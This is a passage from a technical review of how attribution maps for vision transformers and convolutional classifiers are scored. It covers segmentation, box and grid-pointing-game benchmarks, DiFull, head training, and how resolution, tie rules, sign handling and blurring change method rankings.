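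Researchers also use the benchmark to score methods that don't explain a classifier. *ConceptAttention* (2025) makes maps from the internal representations of a text-to-image model and reports state-of-the-art results on ImageNet-Segmentation among zero-shot methods, which get no training for the segmentation task. Maps can therefore be excellent segmentations even when there is no class decision to explain.

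### Same names, different calculations

Kurek and colleagues reran the benchmark while trying to reproduce a 2024 paper by Hu and colleagues on making ViT explanations robust to adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes to an image designed to mislead the network. Without an attack, they ran the methods both with the implementation of Chefer and colleagues and with one based on code from Hu and colleagues. These are the accuracy and mIoU scores, in percent:

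| Method (accuracy / mIoU) | Original paper | Rerun, Chefer version | Rerun, Hu version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 67.84 / 46.37 | 67.87 / 46.37 | 67.87 / 46.37 |
| Rollout | 73.54 / 55.42 | 73.54 / 55.42 | 77.64 / 59.86 |
| Grad-CAM | 64.44 / 40.82 | 65.91 / 41.31 | 65.91 / 41.31 |
| LRP | 51.09 / 32.89 | 50.79 / 32.73 | 66.50 / 40.65 |
| Chefer-LRP | 79.70 / 61.95 | 79.72 / 61.99 | 79.72 / 61.99 |

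The Chefer version reproduces the original table almost exactly, which is good evidence that the scoring is stable. But with the Hu version, LRP gains more than 15 points in accuracy and overtakes Grad-CAM. Rollout gains four points, so Chefer-LRP's lead over it falls from 6.2 points to 2.1.

Kurek and colleagues attribute these differences to the way the code passes relevance back through linear layers. That can explain the difference for LRP but not for rollout, which doesn't use relevance. The new rollout scores almost match another row in the original paper, where Chefer and colleagues tested their own method with the attention weights in place of the gradient. That variant got 77.66% in accuracy, 85.66% in mAP and 59.88% in mIoU, and rollout in the Hu version got 77.64%, 85.65% and 59.86%. So the function labelled "rollout" probably computed this variant, which does use relevance.

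Papers also define the scores differently. Kurek and colleagues write pixel accuracy as TP/n, true positives divided by the number of pixels in the image. If TP counts only correctly marked object pixels, no map could score above f, or about 40% on this dataset, and the 79.72% in their table would be impossible. The formula works if every correctly labelled pixel, including background, counts as a true positive for its own class. *Seg4Diff* (2025), a paper on segmentation with text-to-image models, defines the score this way, with an explicit sum over classes. Code that used TP/n and counted only object pixels would produce a different benchmark, in which marking the whole image as object gives the best possible score.

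The two sets of results diverge more under attack. For Grad-CAM, Hu and colleagues report an mAP of 0.86, whereas Kurek and colleagues got 0.72, about the same as without an attack. Kurek and colleagues also point out that the earlier paper's segmentation scores are strikingly regular, with each method 0.02 below the next in nearly every column. They couldn't explain the discrepancy. Hu and colleagues told them the public code was out of date, but Kurek and colleagues never received the newer version.

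In the rerun, the attack lowered Chefer-LRP's accuracy from 0.80 to 0.73 and its mIoU from 0.62 to 0.52. On DeiT under attack, rollout had a slightly higher mIoU than Chefer-LRP, 0.48 to 0.46. Grad-CAM's accuracy on the ordinary ViT rose from 0.66 to 0.67, although the attack is meant to disrupt the network's behaviour. That rise may be noise, but it shows how little can be inferred about the state of the network from a mediocre accuracy score.

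Image preprocessing can also spoil a comparison. Nishankar and colleagues warn in *HiLRP* that some networks need pixel values from 0 to 1, and that normalising their inputs with the usual ImageNet statistics severely lowers accuracy and invalidates every attribution computed afterwards.

### Turning the map into a box

Researchers often use boxes to test weakly supervised localisation, the task of finding an object with a network that learned only from image labels. Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, used a typical version of the protocol:

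1. Compute the map for the image's true label.
2. Keep the pixels above a threshold, in their case 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.
3. Draw the smallest upright box that contains all of them.
4. Count a success if the IoU of this box with any annotated box for the image is greater than 0.5.

The resulting error rate is the share of images that fail. Some papers count an IoU of exactly 0.5 as a success, which makes little difference in practice.

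A predicted box can't pass unless it covers at least half of the annotated one. A map that correctly marks only a bird's beak therefore fails, unless the beak fills most of the box. A single stray pixel can also make a map fail. Suppose a map marks a square object of 100 x 100 pixels perfectly, plus one pixel that lies 60 pixels beyond the object's right edge and 60 below its lower edge. The enclosing box grows to 160 x 160, the IoU drops to 10,000/25,600 = 0.39, and the map fails. Some protocols avoid this by drawing the box around the largest connected region only. But a box can pass even if the map inside it is mostly empty, because only the outermost marked pixels set the box's edges.

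Dabkowski and Gal trained a second network to produce masks. The training favoured small, smooth masks that select enough of the image for the classifier to recognise the class, and where removing the selected region makes the class hard to recognise. With ResNet-50 as the classifier, the error was 36.7%, compared with 34.3% for a fully supervised VGG network trained on boxes, though the underlying networks differed.

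That result looks less impressive next to the centre-box baseline. For GoogLeNet, Dabkowski and Gal report an error of 36.9% for their method and 46.3% for a fixed box in the middle of every image, so the method removes only about a fifth of the baseline's error.

The fixed box does so well because an IoU threshold of 0.5 is lenient for large, central objects. A centred box covering half the image passes if the annotated box lies inside it and covers more than a quarter of the image, or if the annotated box contains it and is smaller than the whole image. Many ImageNet photographs meet one of these conditions.

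A map can also get a good box score without responding to the class. When Dabkowski and Gal always gave their mask network the correct label in training, it learned to ignore the label and mask the dominant object. They had to supply a false label 30% of the time to prevent this. The box test could hardly have detected the problem on images with one main object.

They also proposed a score that brings the classifier back into the test. The experimenter cuts out the smallest rectangle that contains the whole marked region, resizes it and runs the classifier on it. If a is the rectangle's share of the image area and p is the probability of the class, the score is

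s = log(max(a, 0.05)) − log p

and lower is better. A crop of a quarter of the image that the classifier recognises with a probability of 0.9 gets −1.28, while the whole image at the same probability gets 0.11. This score needs no annotated box and doesn't penalise a map for leaving out parts of the object that the classifier can do without. But the crop may include a lot of unmarked image, and resizing it can distort its proportions, so it isn't a clean test of the marked pixels either.

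### Who chooses the threshold

Many papers choose the threshold that gives their method the best results. Choe, Oh and colleagues objected to this practice in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (2020). Finding the best threshold requires images with annotated locations, so a method tuned this way no longer learns from image labels alone. Tuning on the test images also inflates the score. They argued that image labels are in principle not enough for the task, because if ducks nearly always appear on water, the water may be better evidence for "duck" than the duck's feet are, and a method can't learn from the labels to leave the water out.

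They proposed giving every method the same small, separate set of images with location labels for tuning. They scored each method at its best threshold, or averaged precision over all thresholds, so that the choice of threshold would not decide the ranking. In the 16-cell example, this would give the sparse map and the filled-in map the same score, since each has some threshold that separates the object perfectly.

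Under these rules, the five recent methods tested were not much better than CAM, which dates from 2016. Much of the reported progress had apparently come from tuning on a small set of location labels. A simple model trained directly on those labels did better than all of the methods, so the labels would have been more useful as training data.

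## Scoring on grids of several images

A photograph with one main object can't show whether an attribution map responds to the class it is supposed to explain. For instance, Dabkowski and Gal's mask network learned to ignore its class label and still found the object. The grid pointing game (GridPG) tests whether a map responds to the class by joining photographs of different classes into one image and explaining each class in turn. It needs no boxes or masks, because the target region is the cell that holds the photograph of the class being explained.

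### How GridPG works

Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2021), in *Convolutional Dynamic Alignment Networks for Interpretable Classifications*, introduced GridPG alongside a new type of convolutional network whose class scores split into contributions from each pixel. Experimenters first collect photographs that the network classifies correctly and with high confidence. They join n x n of them, all from different classes, and run the network on the result. For each class in the grid, they compute a map and measure how much of its positive attribution falls in the right cell:

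L_i = Σ_{p in cell i} A⁺(p) / Σ_{all p} A⁺(p)

A⁺(p) is the attribution at pixel p if positive, and zero otherwise. The final score is the average over all cells and grids. The metric is the energy pointing game with a grid cell in place of the bounding box.

The cells are equal in size, so a uniform map scores 1/n², which is 0.25 for a 2 x 2 grid and 0.11 for a 3 x 3 grid. A method that gives the same map for every class also averages exactly 1/n², because its n² scores are shares of a single total and add up to 1. A fixed blob in the middle of the picture therefore scores only 0.25 on a 2 x 2 grid, so favouring the centre no longer helps. Attention rollout also averages 0.25, however accurately it outlines the four objects.

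GridPG is also more lenient because it counts the whole cell as correct, so a map for "dog" that marks only the grass behind the dog gets a perfect score. The grids use photographs that the network already classifies correctly with high confidence, so the score is weak evidence of how well a method explains the network's mistakes.

Papers also differ in how they score maps with no positive attribution, for which the formula divides by zero. Some experimenters give these maps a score of 0, and others leave them out. If a method produces such maps 10% of the time and averages 0.60 on the rest, its result is 0.54 under the first rule and 0.60 under the second.

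### Evidence in the wrong cell

GridPG assumes that the evidence for a class lies only in that class's cell. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, objected that the network takes the whole grid as input, so every cell can influence every class score. Their example has one breed of dog in the top-left cell and another in the bottom-right. The network classifies each photograph correctly when given it alone, but in the grid, the bottom-right dog also affects the score for the top-left breed. A map for the top-left breed that marks both dogs loses points, even though it may correctly show what affected the score.

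Selecting confident predictions doesn't solve the problem, because confidence depends on the gap between logits rather than on their level. Suppose the network gives a photograph's true breed a logit of 15 and a similar breed a logit of 10, with all other classes far below. It then assigns the true breed a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻⁵), or 99.3%. That passes the 99% threshold that Rao and colleagues used, but the photograph still contains plenty of evidence for the other breed.

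### DiFull and DiPart

Rao and colleagues proposed a stricter test, DiFull, short for "fully disconnected". It changes the network so that the other cells can't influence the score:

1. Build a 2 x 2 grid with the same class in the top-left and bottom-right cells and different classes in the other two.
2. Pass each photograph through the convolutional layers separately, so that no filter overlaps two cells.
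3. Give each cell its own copy of the classification head, the last part of the network, which turns features into class scores. Each copy receives features from its own cell only.
4. Explain the score from one of these heads and apply the GridPG formula.

Any attribution outside the target cell is now definitely wrong. Repeating the class in the grid reveals which methods mark everything that looks like that class, whether or not the network used it.

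DiPart, the "partially disconnected" version, keeps the separate heads but runs the convolutional layers on the whole grid, so features near a border can contain some information from the neighbouring cell. This setup is closer to a normal network. In convolutional networks, its results were similar to DiFull's.

The 2022 tests used the convolutional networks VGG11 and ResNet18. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, extended them to larger networks, including VGG19 and ResNet152, with similar results:

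- Input x Gradient and Integrated Gradients, computed at the pixels, scored close to chance on GridPG but almost perfectly on DiFull.
- Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer did well on GridPG and worse on DiFull. It uses one weight per feature map for the whole grid, so it also marked the second, disconnected copy of the class.
- Occlusion did well on DiFull, since covering a disconnected cell can't change the score.
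- RISE did poorly on both tests, because its random masks often cover parts of several cells at once.

Scores also varied with the layer and with smoothing. The gradient methods' near-perfect DiFull scores are less impressive than they look, because the gradient with respect to a disconnected cell is zero by construction. Rao and colleagues regard DiFull as a coarse sanity check that a faithful method must pass. DiFull does not test whether the attribution inside the right cell is correct.

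Whether a method passes can also depend on how the network is written. Rao and colleagues gave a DiFull network two extra units that summed the features of the disconnected cells, one with a plus sign and one with a minus sign. The two cancelled in the next layer, so the predictions stayed the same. But one common LRP rule follows only positive contributions, so it sent nearly all the relevance through the positive unit to cells that had no effect on the score.

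### What a grid does to a vision transformer

The two papers by Rao and colleagues cover only convolutional networks, and the second names ViTs as future work. A grid causes extra problems for a ViT. Experimenters can either shrink the photographs so that the grid fits the normal input size, or keep them at full size and enlarge the input. For a 2 x 2 grid on ViT-B/16, the options compare as follows:

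| | Shrunken cells | Full-size cells |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the grid | 224 x 224 | 448 x 448 |
| Size of each cell | 112 x 112 | 224 x 224 |
| Patches per cell | 49 | 196 |
| Patches in total | 196 | 784 |
| Entries in each attention matrix | 38,809 | 616,225 |
| Position codes | as trained | interpolated |

Shrinking halves the width and height of every object, so a dog that spanned ten patches spans five. The network may classify it less confidently, although the experimenters chose the photograph because the network was confident about it at full size. In a 3 x 3 grid, the shrunken cells also don't line up with the patches, since a row of 14 patches doesn't divide evenly by three. Some patches then contain pieces of two photographs, and a patch-level map can't separate them.

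Full-size cells keep the objects at their normal scale, but the network has learned only 14 x 14 position codes and now needs 28 x 28. The usual solution is to interpolate between the learned codes. Dosovitskiy and colleagues did this and then trained the network further at a higher resolution, but GridPG tests normally involve no further training. A dog in the middle of the top-left cell also gets position codes that the network learned for the upper left of a whole picture.

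With either option, attention connects the cells from the first layer on. Methods that treat a late patch token as a description of its original square can therefore place the influence of a car in a neighbouring cell in the dog's cell.

Each cell's share of the attention also depends on the other cells, because the attention weights of each token must sum to one. Suppose that, before this normalisation, the class token's weights add up to 3 for the dog's cell and 1 for each of the other three. The dog's cell gets 3/6, or half, of the attention. If the experimenter replaces one of the other photographs with one whose weights add up to 4, the dog's share drops to 3/9, even though the dog hasn't changed and the new photograph need not look like a dog. So the choice of other photographs can affect the score even without the shared features that Rao and colleagues were concerned about.

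Finally, grids look unlike ImageNet photographs, which usually have one main subject and always have one label. The network's probabilities sum to one, so it can't assign 99% to each of four classes at once. If it responds only weakly to the dog in the grid, a poor map for "dog" may accurately reflect that response. Experimenters could check for this by reporting how often the four correct classes get the four highest logits.

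### Disconnecting the cells in a transformer

A transformer version of DiFull would have to block attention between cells in every layer and give each cell its own class token and full set of position codes. The attention matrix would then consist of four separate 197 x 197 blocks. The other steps process each token separately, so they wouldn't carry information between cells. The result would be the same as running the network on each of the four photographs alone.

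Disconnecting the cells would remove any doubt about which cell the evidence came from, but many ViT methods would pass automatically. Attention rollout, for instance, would get a perfect score even though it ignores the class, because multiplying block-diagonal attention matrices gives another block-diagonal matrix. The test would be more informative for Grad-CAM, which could still mark a disconnected cell if it averages gradients over the whole grid.

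DiPart is harder to transfer to ViTs because it relies on a property of convolutional networks, where most features depend mainly on a limited area around them. In a ViT, patch tokens can collect information from the whole grid in the first layer, so giving each cell its own classification head at the end would leave the cells almost as connected as before. Both ViT studies below use ordinary GridPG, so the objection by Rao and colleagues applies to all their grid scores.

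### DAVE: grid scores beside box scores

Wróbel and colleagues tested their method, DAVE, with both GridPG and a box-based energy pointing game. Their four standard networks are the original ViT, DeiT, its successor DeiT III, and a DINO model, all Base size with 16-pixel patches. DINO trains a backbone without labels, so they added a linear classification head and trained it on ImageNet. They used 500 grids of 2 x 2 photographs and left out maps with no positive attribution. They give 224 x 224 as the input size for all the networks but don't say whether they shrank the cells.

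The paper describes GridPG in two ways. The main text presents it as a test of whether the map's highest point lies inside the object, which would make it a pointing game. The appendix gives the formula that Böhle and colleagues use, the share of positive attribution in the right cell. The table below follows the appendix and reads the grid scores as shares. The GridPG score comes first in each cell and the box score second, both in percent:

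| Method | ViT-B | DeiT-B | DeiT III-B | DINO-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input x Gradient | 32.67 / 55.33 | 30.25 / 62.72 | 30.01 / 67.32 | 33.28 / 69.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 39.86 / 58.51 | 36.11 / 64.22 | 31.68 / 68.12 | 36.98 / 72.15 |
| SmoothGrad | 34.27 / 56.02 | 30.18 / 60.78 | 31.48 / 68.10 | 33.13 / 70.93 |
| LeGrad | 47.71 / 80.06 | 42.58 / 77.83 | 34.62 / 77.54 | 28.96 / 82.26 |
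| AttnLRP | 58.40 / 60.75 | 54.63 / 68.16 | 53.84 / 77.65 | 37.49 / 75.98 |
| Chefer-LRP | 54.98 / 80.82 | 55.47 / 79.62 | 52.27 / 81.94 | 49.99 / 81.56 |
| DAVE | 60.19 / 78.60 | 63.52 / 82.23 | 65.76 / 82.43 | 51.33 / 83.38 |

DAVE has the highest GridPG score on all four networks and the highest box score on three. Its margin depends on the test. On DeiT III, it leads the next-best method by 11.9 points on GridPG but by only 0.5 on the box score. On the original ViT, it ranks first on GridPG but third on the box score, behind Chefer-LRP and LeGrad. Its GridPG leads on the original ViT and DINO are under two points, and the table has no confidence intervals, so these leads may not be meaningful.

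On the original ViT, AttnLRP scores 10.7 points higher than LeGrad on GridPG but 19.3 points lower on the boxes. On DINO, LeGrad ranks last of the seven methods on GridPG, only four points above the floor, but second on the boxes.

The most likely explanation is that the tests penalise different errors. LeGrad seems to mark objects well but to respond weakly to the class. Marking the main object is enough for a high box score in an ordinary photograph, but marking all four objects equally in a grid gives a score of 25%. AttnLRP seems to select the right photograph more often but to spread its attribution over that photograph's background, which lowers the box score but not the GridPG score.

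The box scores can also vary less between methods, because ImageNet's boxes are often large. Input x Gradient scores within nine points of the grid floor on every network, yet 55% to 70% of its positive attribution falls inside the boxes.

This explanation can't be confirmed from the table, because the two tests use different images and some methods may perform worse on grids. Experimenters could test it by dividing each grid map's positive attribution into three parts: the right object, the rest of its cell, and the other cells. Background noise would show up in the rest of the cell, and weak class response in the other cells.

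### B-cos transformers

Wróbel and colleagues also tested two B-cos ViTs, which their designers built to be easier to explain. A B-cos layer multiplies the usual weighted sum by a power of the cosine between the input and the weights:

output = |cos(x, w)|^(B−1) · wᵀx

With B = 2, a unit responds strongly only if its input points in nearly the same direction as its weights, so training pushes the weights to resemble the patterns they detect. For a given image, the network is equivalent to a linear map, W(x). Multiplying the row for a class by the pixel values gives a built-in explanation of each pixel's contribution to the class score.

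The second network, B-cos-ViT-C, begins with a few convolutional layers. These are the GridPG and box scores, in percent:

| Method | B-cos-ViT | B-cos-ViT-C |
|---|---|---|
| Input x Gradient | 55.71 / 65.29 | 55.38 / 66.72 |
| Integrated Gradients | 57.98 / 65.33 | 57.68 / 67.75 |
| SmoothGrad | 60.27 / 68.16 | 61.30 / 69.59 |
| Built-in explanation | 79.67 / 69.41 | 87.66 / 75.61 |
| DAVE | 84.00 / 78.55 | 88.43 / 79.63 |

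On GridPG, B-cos-ViT's built-in explanations score at least 14 points higher than any result on the standard ViTs. On the bounding-box test, however, they score 69.41%, below the 80.82% for Chefer-LRP on the standard ViT-B. The ranking of networks, as well as of methods, therefore depends on the test.

DAVE's lead over the built-in explanation is harder to interpret. The built-in map divides up the score that the network computed for this image. DAVE averages over slightly changed copies of the image, so its map also describes how the network behaves on similar images. That may make the map cleaner and more useful to look at, but a higher localisation score doesn't mean it explains this prediction more accurately. Wróbel and colleagues also ran a faithfulness test on B-cos-ViT, removing the least important pixels first. They call DAVE competitive with the built-in explanation on that test,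 although it led by nine points on the boxes.

### The same predictions, different scores

A grid score can change a lot without any change in what the network predicts. Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025), in *How to Probe*, traced this to the training of the classification head. Most classifiers train with cross-entropy loss, which uses the softmax probabilities

p_c = exp(w_c·a) / Σ_k exp(w_k·a)

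where a is the backbone's output and w_c is the head's weight vector for class c. Adding the same vector d to every class's weights multiplies the numerator and each term of the sum by exp(d·a), which cancels. The probabilities and the loss stay the same, so training has no reason to prefer one version of the head. But the logits change, and so do the maps that explain them.

Suppose a head adds up contributions from the four cells of a grid, and the dog is in the first cell:

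| | Dog's cell | Each other cell | Logit for "dog" | GridPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original head | +4 | −1 | 1 | 4/4 = 1.00 |
| Added to every class | 0 | +3 | +9 | |
| New head | +4 | +2 | 10 | 4/10 = 0.40 |

Every class gains the same 9 points, so the predictions don't change, but the GridPG score for "dog" falls from 1.00 to 0.40. Gairola and colleagues built two such heads for a real network. LRP scored 65.7% with one and 11.9% with the other.

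Both maps may be faithful to the logits they explain, but a single logit doesn't determine the prediction, which depends on how the logits compare. For methods that split the logit linearly into contributions, explaining the difference between the class's logit and the average logit would remove the part of the map that all classes share.

Gairola and colleagues instead changed the loss. Binary cross-entropy (BCE) treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, so raising all the logits together makes the wrong classes look more likely and increases the loss. They trained one head with each loss on the same frozen backbones. These are the results for Chefer-LRP on ViT-B/16, in percent, with cross-entropy before the arrow and BCE after it:

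| Backbone training | Accuracy | GridPG | Boxes under 25% of the image | Boxes up to 100% of the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With labels | 73.2 → 72.8 | 34 → 50 | 26.4 → 28.2 | 71.0 → 72.1 |
| DINO | 77.2 → 77.6 | 31 → 43 | 40.2 → 41.7 | 77.5 → 77.7 |
| MoCo v3 | 76.3 → 75.1 | 48 → 52 | 34.2 → 36.5 | 76.1 → 76.5 |

On the backbone trained with labels, changing the loss raised GridPG by about 16 points but the overall box score by only 1.1, and it barely affected accuracy. The GridPG gain is larger than many of the gaps between attribution methods, and it varies by method. The perturbation method ViT-CX gained only 0.7 points on the same backbone, so the choice of loss could change the ranking.

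Wróbel and colleagues trained the DINO head in their DAVE experiments with cross-entropy, so LeGrad's poor grid score there might improve with BCE. The high GridPG scores of the B-cos networks may also come partly from how the head was trained. Gairola and colleagues found that BCE raised the score of the built-in explanation from 61% to 84% on a B-cos ViT trained with labels, and from 47% to 80% on a small B-cos ViT trained with DINO.

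BCE also helped on a convolutional network, raising LRP's GridPG score from 52% to 92% on a DINO-trained ResNet-50. Input x Gradient and Grad-CAM didn't improve consistently on conventional networks. A more powerful head helped in some cases. Replacing the linear head of the Base-size B-cos ViT with a three-layer B-cos head raised GridPG from 80.3% to 83.4% and accuracy from 77.3% to 79.7%. With ordinary multi-layer heads on ResNet-50, accuracy rose but GridPG often fell.

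These scores are hard to compare with those of Wróbel and colleagues. For Chefer-LRP on DINO with a cross-entropy head, Gairola and colleagues report 31%, while Wróbel and colleagues report 49.99%. Gairola and colleagues describe 3 x 3 grids in their appendix, but their figures show 2 x 2 grids. If the grids were 3 x 3, their score is 22% of the way from the floor to a perfect score, compared with 33% for Wróbel and colleagues. If the grids were 2 x 2, it is only 8% of the way. Gairola and colleagues also chose the most confidently classified photographs separately for each network, so different networks were tested on different grids.

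The rollout results are also suspicious. Gairola and colleagues report that BCE improved rollout's GridPG score by 4.8 points on DINO and 3.3 on MoCo v3. With a frozen backbone, plain rollout doesn't depend on the head, so its score should stay exactly at the floor if every cell counts. The code may have computed something other than plain rollout, as a function labelled "rollout" probably did in the rerun by Kurek and colleagues. GridPG can expose this kind of error because a class-blind method has a known score.

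## How resolution, smoothing, sign and layer change a score

Before scoring an attribution map, experimenters may enlarge it, deal with its negative values and blur it. They also choose the network layer at which to compute it. These choices don't change the network's prediction, but each can change which method ranks first.

### Enlarging a patch map

Suppose a ViT-B/16 map has ten non-zero patches. Nine form a 3 x 3 block, each with a value of 9.5, and the object fills exactly that block. The tenth has a value of 10 and is on the background, at least one patch away from the block. Nearest-neighbour enlargement copies a patch's value to all 256 of its pixels. Bilinear enlargement interpolates linearly between neighbouring patch centres.

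| | Nearest neighbour | Bilinear |
|---|---|---|
| Highest value on the background | 10 | 9.4 |
| Highest value on the object | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Pixels with any attribution | 2,560 | 5,120 |
| Pointing game | miss | hit |
| Energy on the object | 0.90 | 0.75 |

The same map does better on one score and worse on the other. Energy falls because bilinear enlargement spreads attribution across the object's outline. The same total now covers twice as many pixels. Small objects lose the most. A single hot patch surrounded by zeros keeps (3/4)² = 56% of its attribution inside its own square, while the 3 x 3 block keeps 84%. Methods that compute their maps at 224 x 224 pixels, such as AttnLRP, avoid this loss, so bilinear enlargement puts LeGrad at a disadvantage against them when the masks are small.

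The peak moves because a patch is 16 pixels wide, an even number, so no pixel lies exactly at its centre. The closest pixels are half a pixel off in each direction, where the isolated patch's value has fallen to 10 × (31/32)² ≈ 9.4. Pixels in the middle of the block stay at 9.5 because their neighbours are equally high, which leaves them higher than any pixel in the isolated patch. This reversal needs two nearly equal peaks, so it should be rarer than the loss of energy.

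*Playing the Network Backward* (2026), which compares attribution methods on ViT-B/16 and two convolutional networks, enlarges Chefer-LRP's maps with nearest-neighbour interpolation. Rao and colleagues instead use bilinear interpolation, which they say slightly lowers DiFull scores that would otherwise be perfect.

### What counts as a hit when pixels tie

After nearest-neighbour enlargement, all 256 pixels of the strongest patch share the maximum, so the pointing game needs a rule for ties. Quantus, a widely used library of scores for attribution maps, has a generous rule that counts a hit if any of the tied pixels lies in the annotated region.

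Counting a hit when any of the tied highest-scoring pixels lies on the object favours maps that are constant over large areas. LIME and KernelSHAP, for example, give every pixel in an image segment the same value. If the top segment has 1,000 pixels and only 50 of them lie on the object, the map gets a full hit, although a pixel drawn at random from the segment would land on the object only 5% of the time. A map with the same value everywhere always scores a hit, because its maximum covers the whole image.

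Some other software checks only one point per map, so a tie doesn't give the map extra chances. TorchRay first converts the map to a single point, usually its maximum, according to Facebook Research's *pointing game* documentation. The explanation toolkit of MindSpore, a machine-learning framework, also looks up one position.

Ties also affect top-k intersection. With k = 1,000, the setting in *Playing the Network Backward*, the top pixels in a patch map are three whole patches and 232 of the 256 pixels in a fourth. Which 24 pixels are left out depends on how the sorting routine breaks ties.

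### The pointing game at matched resolution

An appendix to *Playing the Network Backward* measures how much the tie rule matters. It scores maps for the labelled class against masks on 565 test images from 50 ImageNet-S classes. Most methods with adjustable settings were tuned on a separate set of 50 images.

The appendix reports three versions of the pointing game. One uses the Quantus tie rule. Another gives the chance that a single pixel, drawn at random from those at the maximum, lies on the object. For the third, the experimenters average every map over the same grid of 16 x 16-pixel cells before they look for the peak. These are the results for ViT-B/16, in percent, with the typical (median) number of pixels at the maximum:

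| Method | Pixels at the maximum | Quantus tie rule | One random maximal pixel | 16 x 16-pixel cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 1,031 | 96.1 | 83.3 | 90.3 |
| LIME | 1,104 | 89.7 | 69.3 | 78.6 |
| Chefer-LRP | 256 | 87.8 | 78.4 | 87.8 |
| LRP-γ | 1 | 87.3 | 87.3 | 96.8 |
| AttnLRP | 1 | 85.5 | 85.5 | 92.6 |
| Routing Game, averaged | 1 | 85.5 | 85.5 | 91.9 |
| LRP-ε | 1 | 83.4 | 83.4 | 90.4 |
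| Routing Game | 1 | 82.5 | 82.5 | 88.8 |
| CheferCAM | 256 | 74.3 | 67.0 | 74.3 |
| DAVE | 1 | 71.7 | 71.7 | 78.1 |
| SmoothGrad | 1 | 70.6 | 70.6 | 83.5 |
| Attention rollout | 256 | 56.5 | 51.6 | 56.5 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1 | 51.3 | 51.3 | 54.3 |
| Gradient | 1 | 36.1 | 36.1 | 38.2 |

LRP-ε is the basic LRP rule with a small constant that prevents division by numbers near zero, and LRP-γ gives extra weight to positive contributions. The paper's own method, the Routing Game, is a form of LRP derived by treating the backward pass as a two-player game. Its averaged version combines maps from 50 transformed copies of the image.

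KernelSHAP leads LRP-γ by 8.8 points under the tie rule but trails it by 4.0 when one random pixel is used instead. The same change drops LIME from second place to tenth. Neither method's maps have changed, so KernelSHAP's lead comes entirely from the tie rule.

LRP-γ and AttnLRP lead once all the maps have the same resolution, but this test is lenient too. The three patch-based methods, Chefer-LRP, CheferCAM and rollout, get the same scores as under the tie rule, as expected if the cells coincide with the patches and a cell counts as a hit when any part of it touches the object. The pixel-level methods benefit from the same leniency, which accounts for some of their gains. Averaging also removes isolated noisy pixels. This probably explains why SmoothGrad gains 12.9 points and the plain gradient only 2.1, since the gradient also seems to be wrong over larger areas. KernelSHAP may still have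 a slight advantage, because several cells can lie entirely inside its top segment and tie.

Resolution can matter even more on a convolutional network. On VGG-16, LRP-γ had the lowest pointing game score of all the methods, 69.2%. Averaged over cells, it scored 90.8%, less than two points behind the best method.

The tie rule may also have influenced the benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues, who used Quantus too. In their pointing game on ViT-B/16, LIME came second, scoring 87% against bounding boxes, ahead of SmoothGrad and AttnLRP. They describe the score as using a single maximal pixel, but if Quantus applied its tie rule, LIME's result would be partly due to the size of its segments.

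### Negative values

The treatment of negative values changes a single map's energy score, and it can also reverse the order of two methods. In this example, methods A and B each produce a map with one object cell and three background cells:

| | Object | Background | Background | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | +6 | +2 | −7 | 0 |
| Method B | +6 | +4 | 0 | 0 |

The energy on the object depends on what the experimenter does with the −7:

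| Treatment | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Keep positive values only | 6/8 = 0.75 | 6/10 = 0.60 |
| Take absolute values | 6/15 = 0.40 | 6/10 = 0.60 |
| Stretch the signed map to run from 0 to 1 | 13/29 = 0.45 | 6/10 = 0.60 |

Method A wins if only positive values count and loses under the other two treatments. With absolute values, it also fails the pointing game, because its largest value is on the background. Suppose the cell with −7 shows a second animal that lowers the score for the class. Method A is then right to mark the cell, but using absolute values counts this as a localisation error. Keeping only positive values avoids the penalty but gives no credit for finding the counter-evidence.

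Min-max scaling, which rescales a map to run from 0 to 1, distorts the map most when applied directly to signed values. In method A's map, it raises the irrelevant cell from 0 to 7/13, more than half the maximum.

The main treatments all appear in published comparisons:

- Rao and colleagues and Wróbel and colleagues keep positive values only.
- Vandersmissen and Oramas (2024), in *On the Coherency of Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Explanations*, remove negative values and then apply min-max scaling. They warn that the scaled values are only relative, so care is needed when comparing one map with another.
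- Nishankar and colleagues take absolute values and then apply min-max scaling.
- *Playing the Network Backward* takes absolute values and divides them by the largest.

The last two treatments can also give different results, even for a map without negative values. Dividing by the maximum leaves energy unchanged, but min-max scaling removes any constant background. Suppose a rollout map has 40% of its attribution on an object that covers 20% of the image, and a constant background makes up half of the map's total. Min-max scaling then raises the energy from 0.40 to (0.40 − 0.5 × 0.20)/0.5 = 0.60.

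Sign handling may be one reason papers disagree about DAVE. On the original ViT, Wróbel and colleagues found DAVE almost 18 points ahead of AttnLRP, using positive values and ImageNet boxes. *Playing the Network Backward*, using absolute values and PASCAL VOC 2012 masks, reports 33.4% for DAVE and 40.4% for AttnLRP. The images, regions, trained weights and method settings also differ, so the effect of sign handling can't be isolated from these numbers. Scoring the same set of maps both ways would measure it.

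An attribution method can also favour positive values by design. Rao and colleagues varied LRP's γ on convolutional networks and found that values up to 0.01 gave poor GridPG scores, especially at the pixels, while higher values gave good ones. They suggest that a high γ preserves the signs found near the output all the way back to the image, which suits a score that counts only positive attribution. But the map then reflects less of the negative evidence that the network processed along the way. In the ViT-B/16 comparison, the γ chosen for LRP-γ on the tuning images was 2, the largest candidate value.

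### Blurring the map

Rao and colleagues also blurred finished maps from Input x Gradient and Integrated Gradients with a Gaussian filter. Unlike SmoothGrad, blurring needs no further passes through the network. On VGG19, GridPG scores rose as the filter got wider. With a filter 257 pixels across, wider than a grid cell, Integrated Gradients computed at the input pixels scored higher than Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer.

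The improvement depends on blurring before removing negative values, so that the evidence in an area adds up and noise with alternating signs cancels out. Suppose two neighbouring object pixels have values of +5 and −1, and two neighbouring background pixels have +5 and −5. Removing the negative values first gives the object 5/10 = 0.50 of the attribution. Averaging each pair first gives +2 on the object and 0 on the background, so the object gets all of it.

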